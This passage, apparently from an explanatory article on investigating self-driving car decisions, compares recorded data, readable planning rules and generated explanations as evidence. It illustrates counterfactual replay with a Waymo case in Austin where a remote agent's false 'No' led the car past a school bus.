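|---|---|---|
| Readable planning rules | What the planner should have done with a given list of objects and answers, and whether two rules conflict | Whether that list matched the street |
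| Recorded data | What the cameras captured, what the system detected, what an agent answered, and when the car moved | Why a neural network interpreted an image as it did |
| Generated explanations | A possible cause to check first | Whether the stated reason was the real one |

Generated explanations are the weakest evidence, partly because of how researchers have built them. According to Omeiza and colleagues, people typically watch a vehicle and write down plausible reasons for its behaviour, and researchers then train a neural network to produce similar reasons. The people writing the reasons didn't know what had happened inside the driving system, so the network learns to produce an observer's explanations. Omeiza and colleagues think that data from intermediate steps such as planning could make explanations more faithful, but nearly all the driving datasets they surveyed lacked it.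 They suggest decision trees and navigation graphs as a readable basis for explanations.

The recorded prompt and the agent's "No" are much more informative than either of two explanations the Waymo car in Austin might have produced. The first, "I drove on because other vehicles were passing", would sound reasonable because four vehicles had just passed, but it could lead an investigator to spend weeks studying how the car responds to traffic. The second, "I drove on because there was no school bus with active signals", might be faithful to the planner's reasoning but would leave out that a person had supplied the false fact.

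Recordings and readable rules are most useful together, because investigators can rerun the decision. They first run the same version of the car's software on the recorded data and check that it drives past the bus again. Then they change the agent's answer to "Yes". If the simulated car stays where it is, the answer made the difference. They can also leave the "No" in place and restore the old priority rule, to see whether Waymo's edit had any effect in this case. Each test alters only one thing, as deleting the asthma term did for the pneumonia patient.

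Such a test requires the company to keep old software versions, record the exchange with the remote agent and store enough sensor data to recreate the scene. An end-to-end system is harder to test this way because it may have no separate planner or list of objects to change. Investigators could still alter the camera images, for instance by removing the stop arms, and see whether the car behaves differently. They would learn what affects its behaviour, but they would have no written rule to edit.
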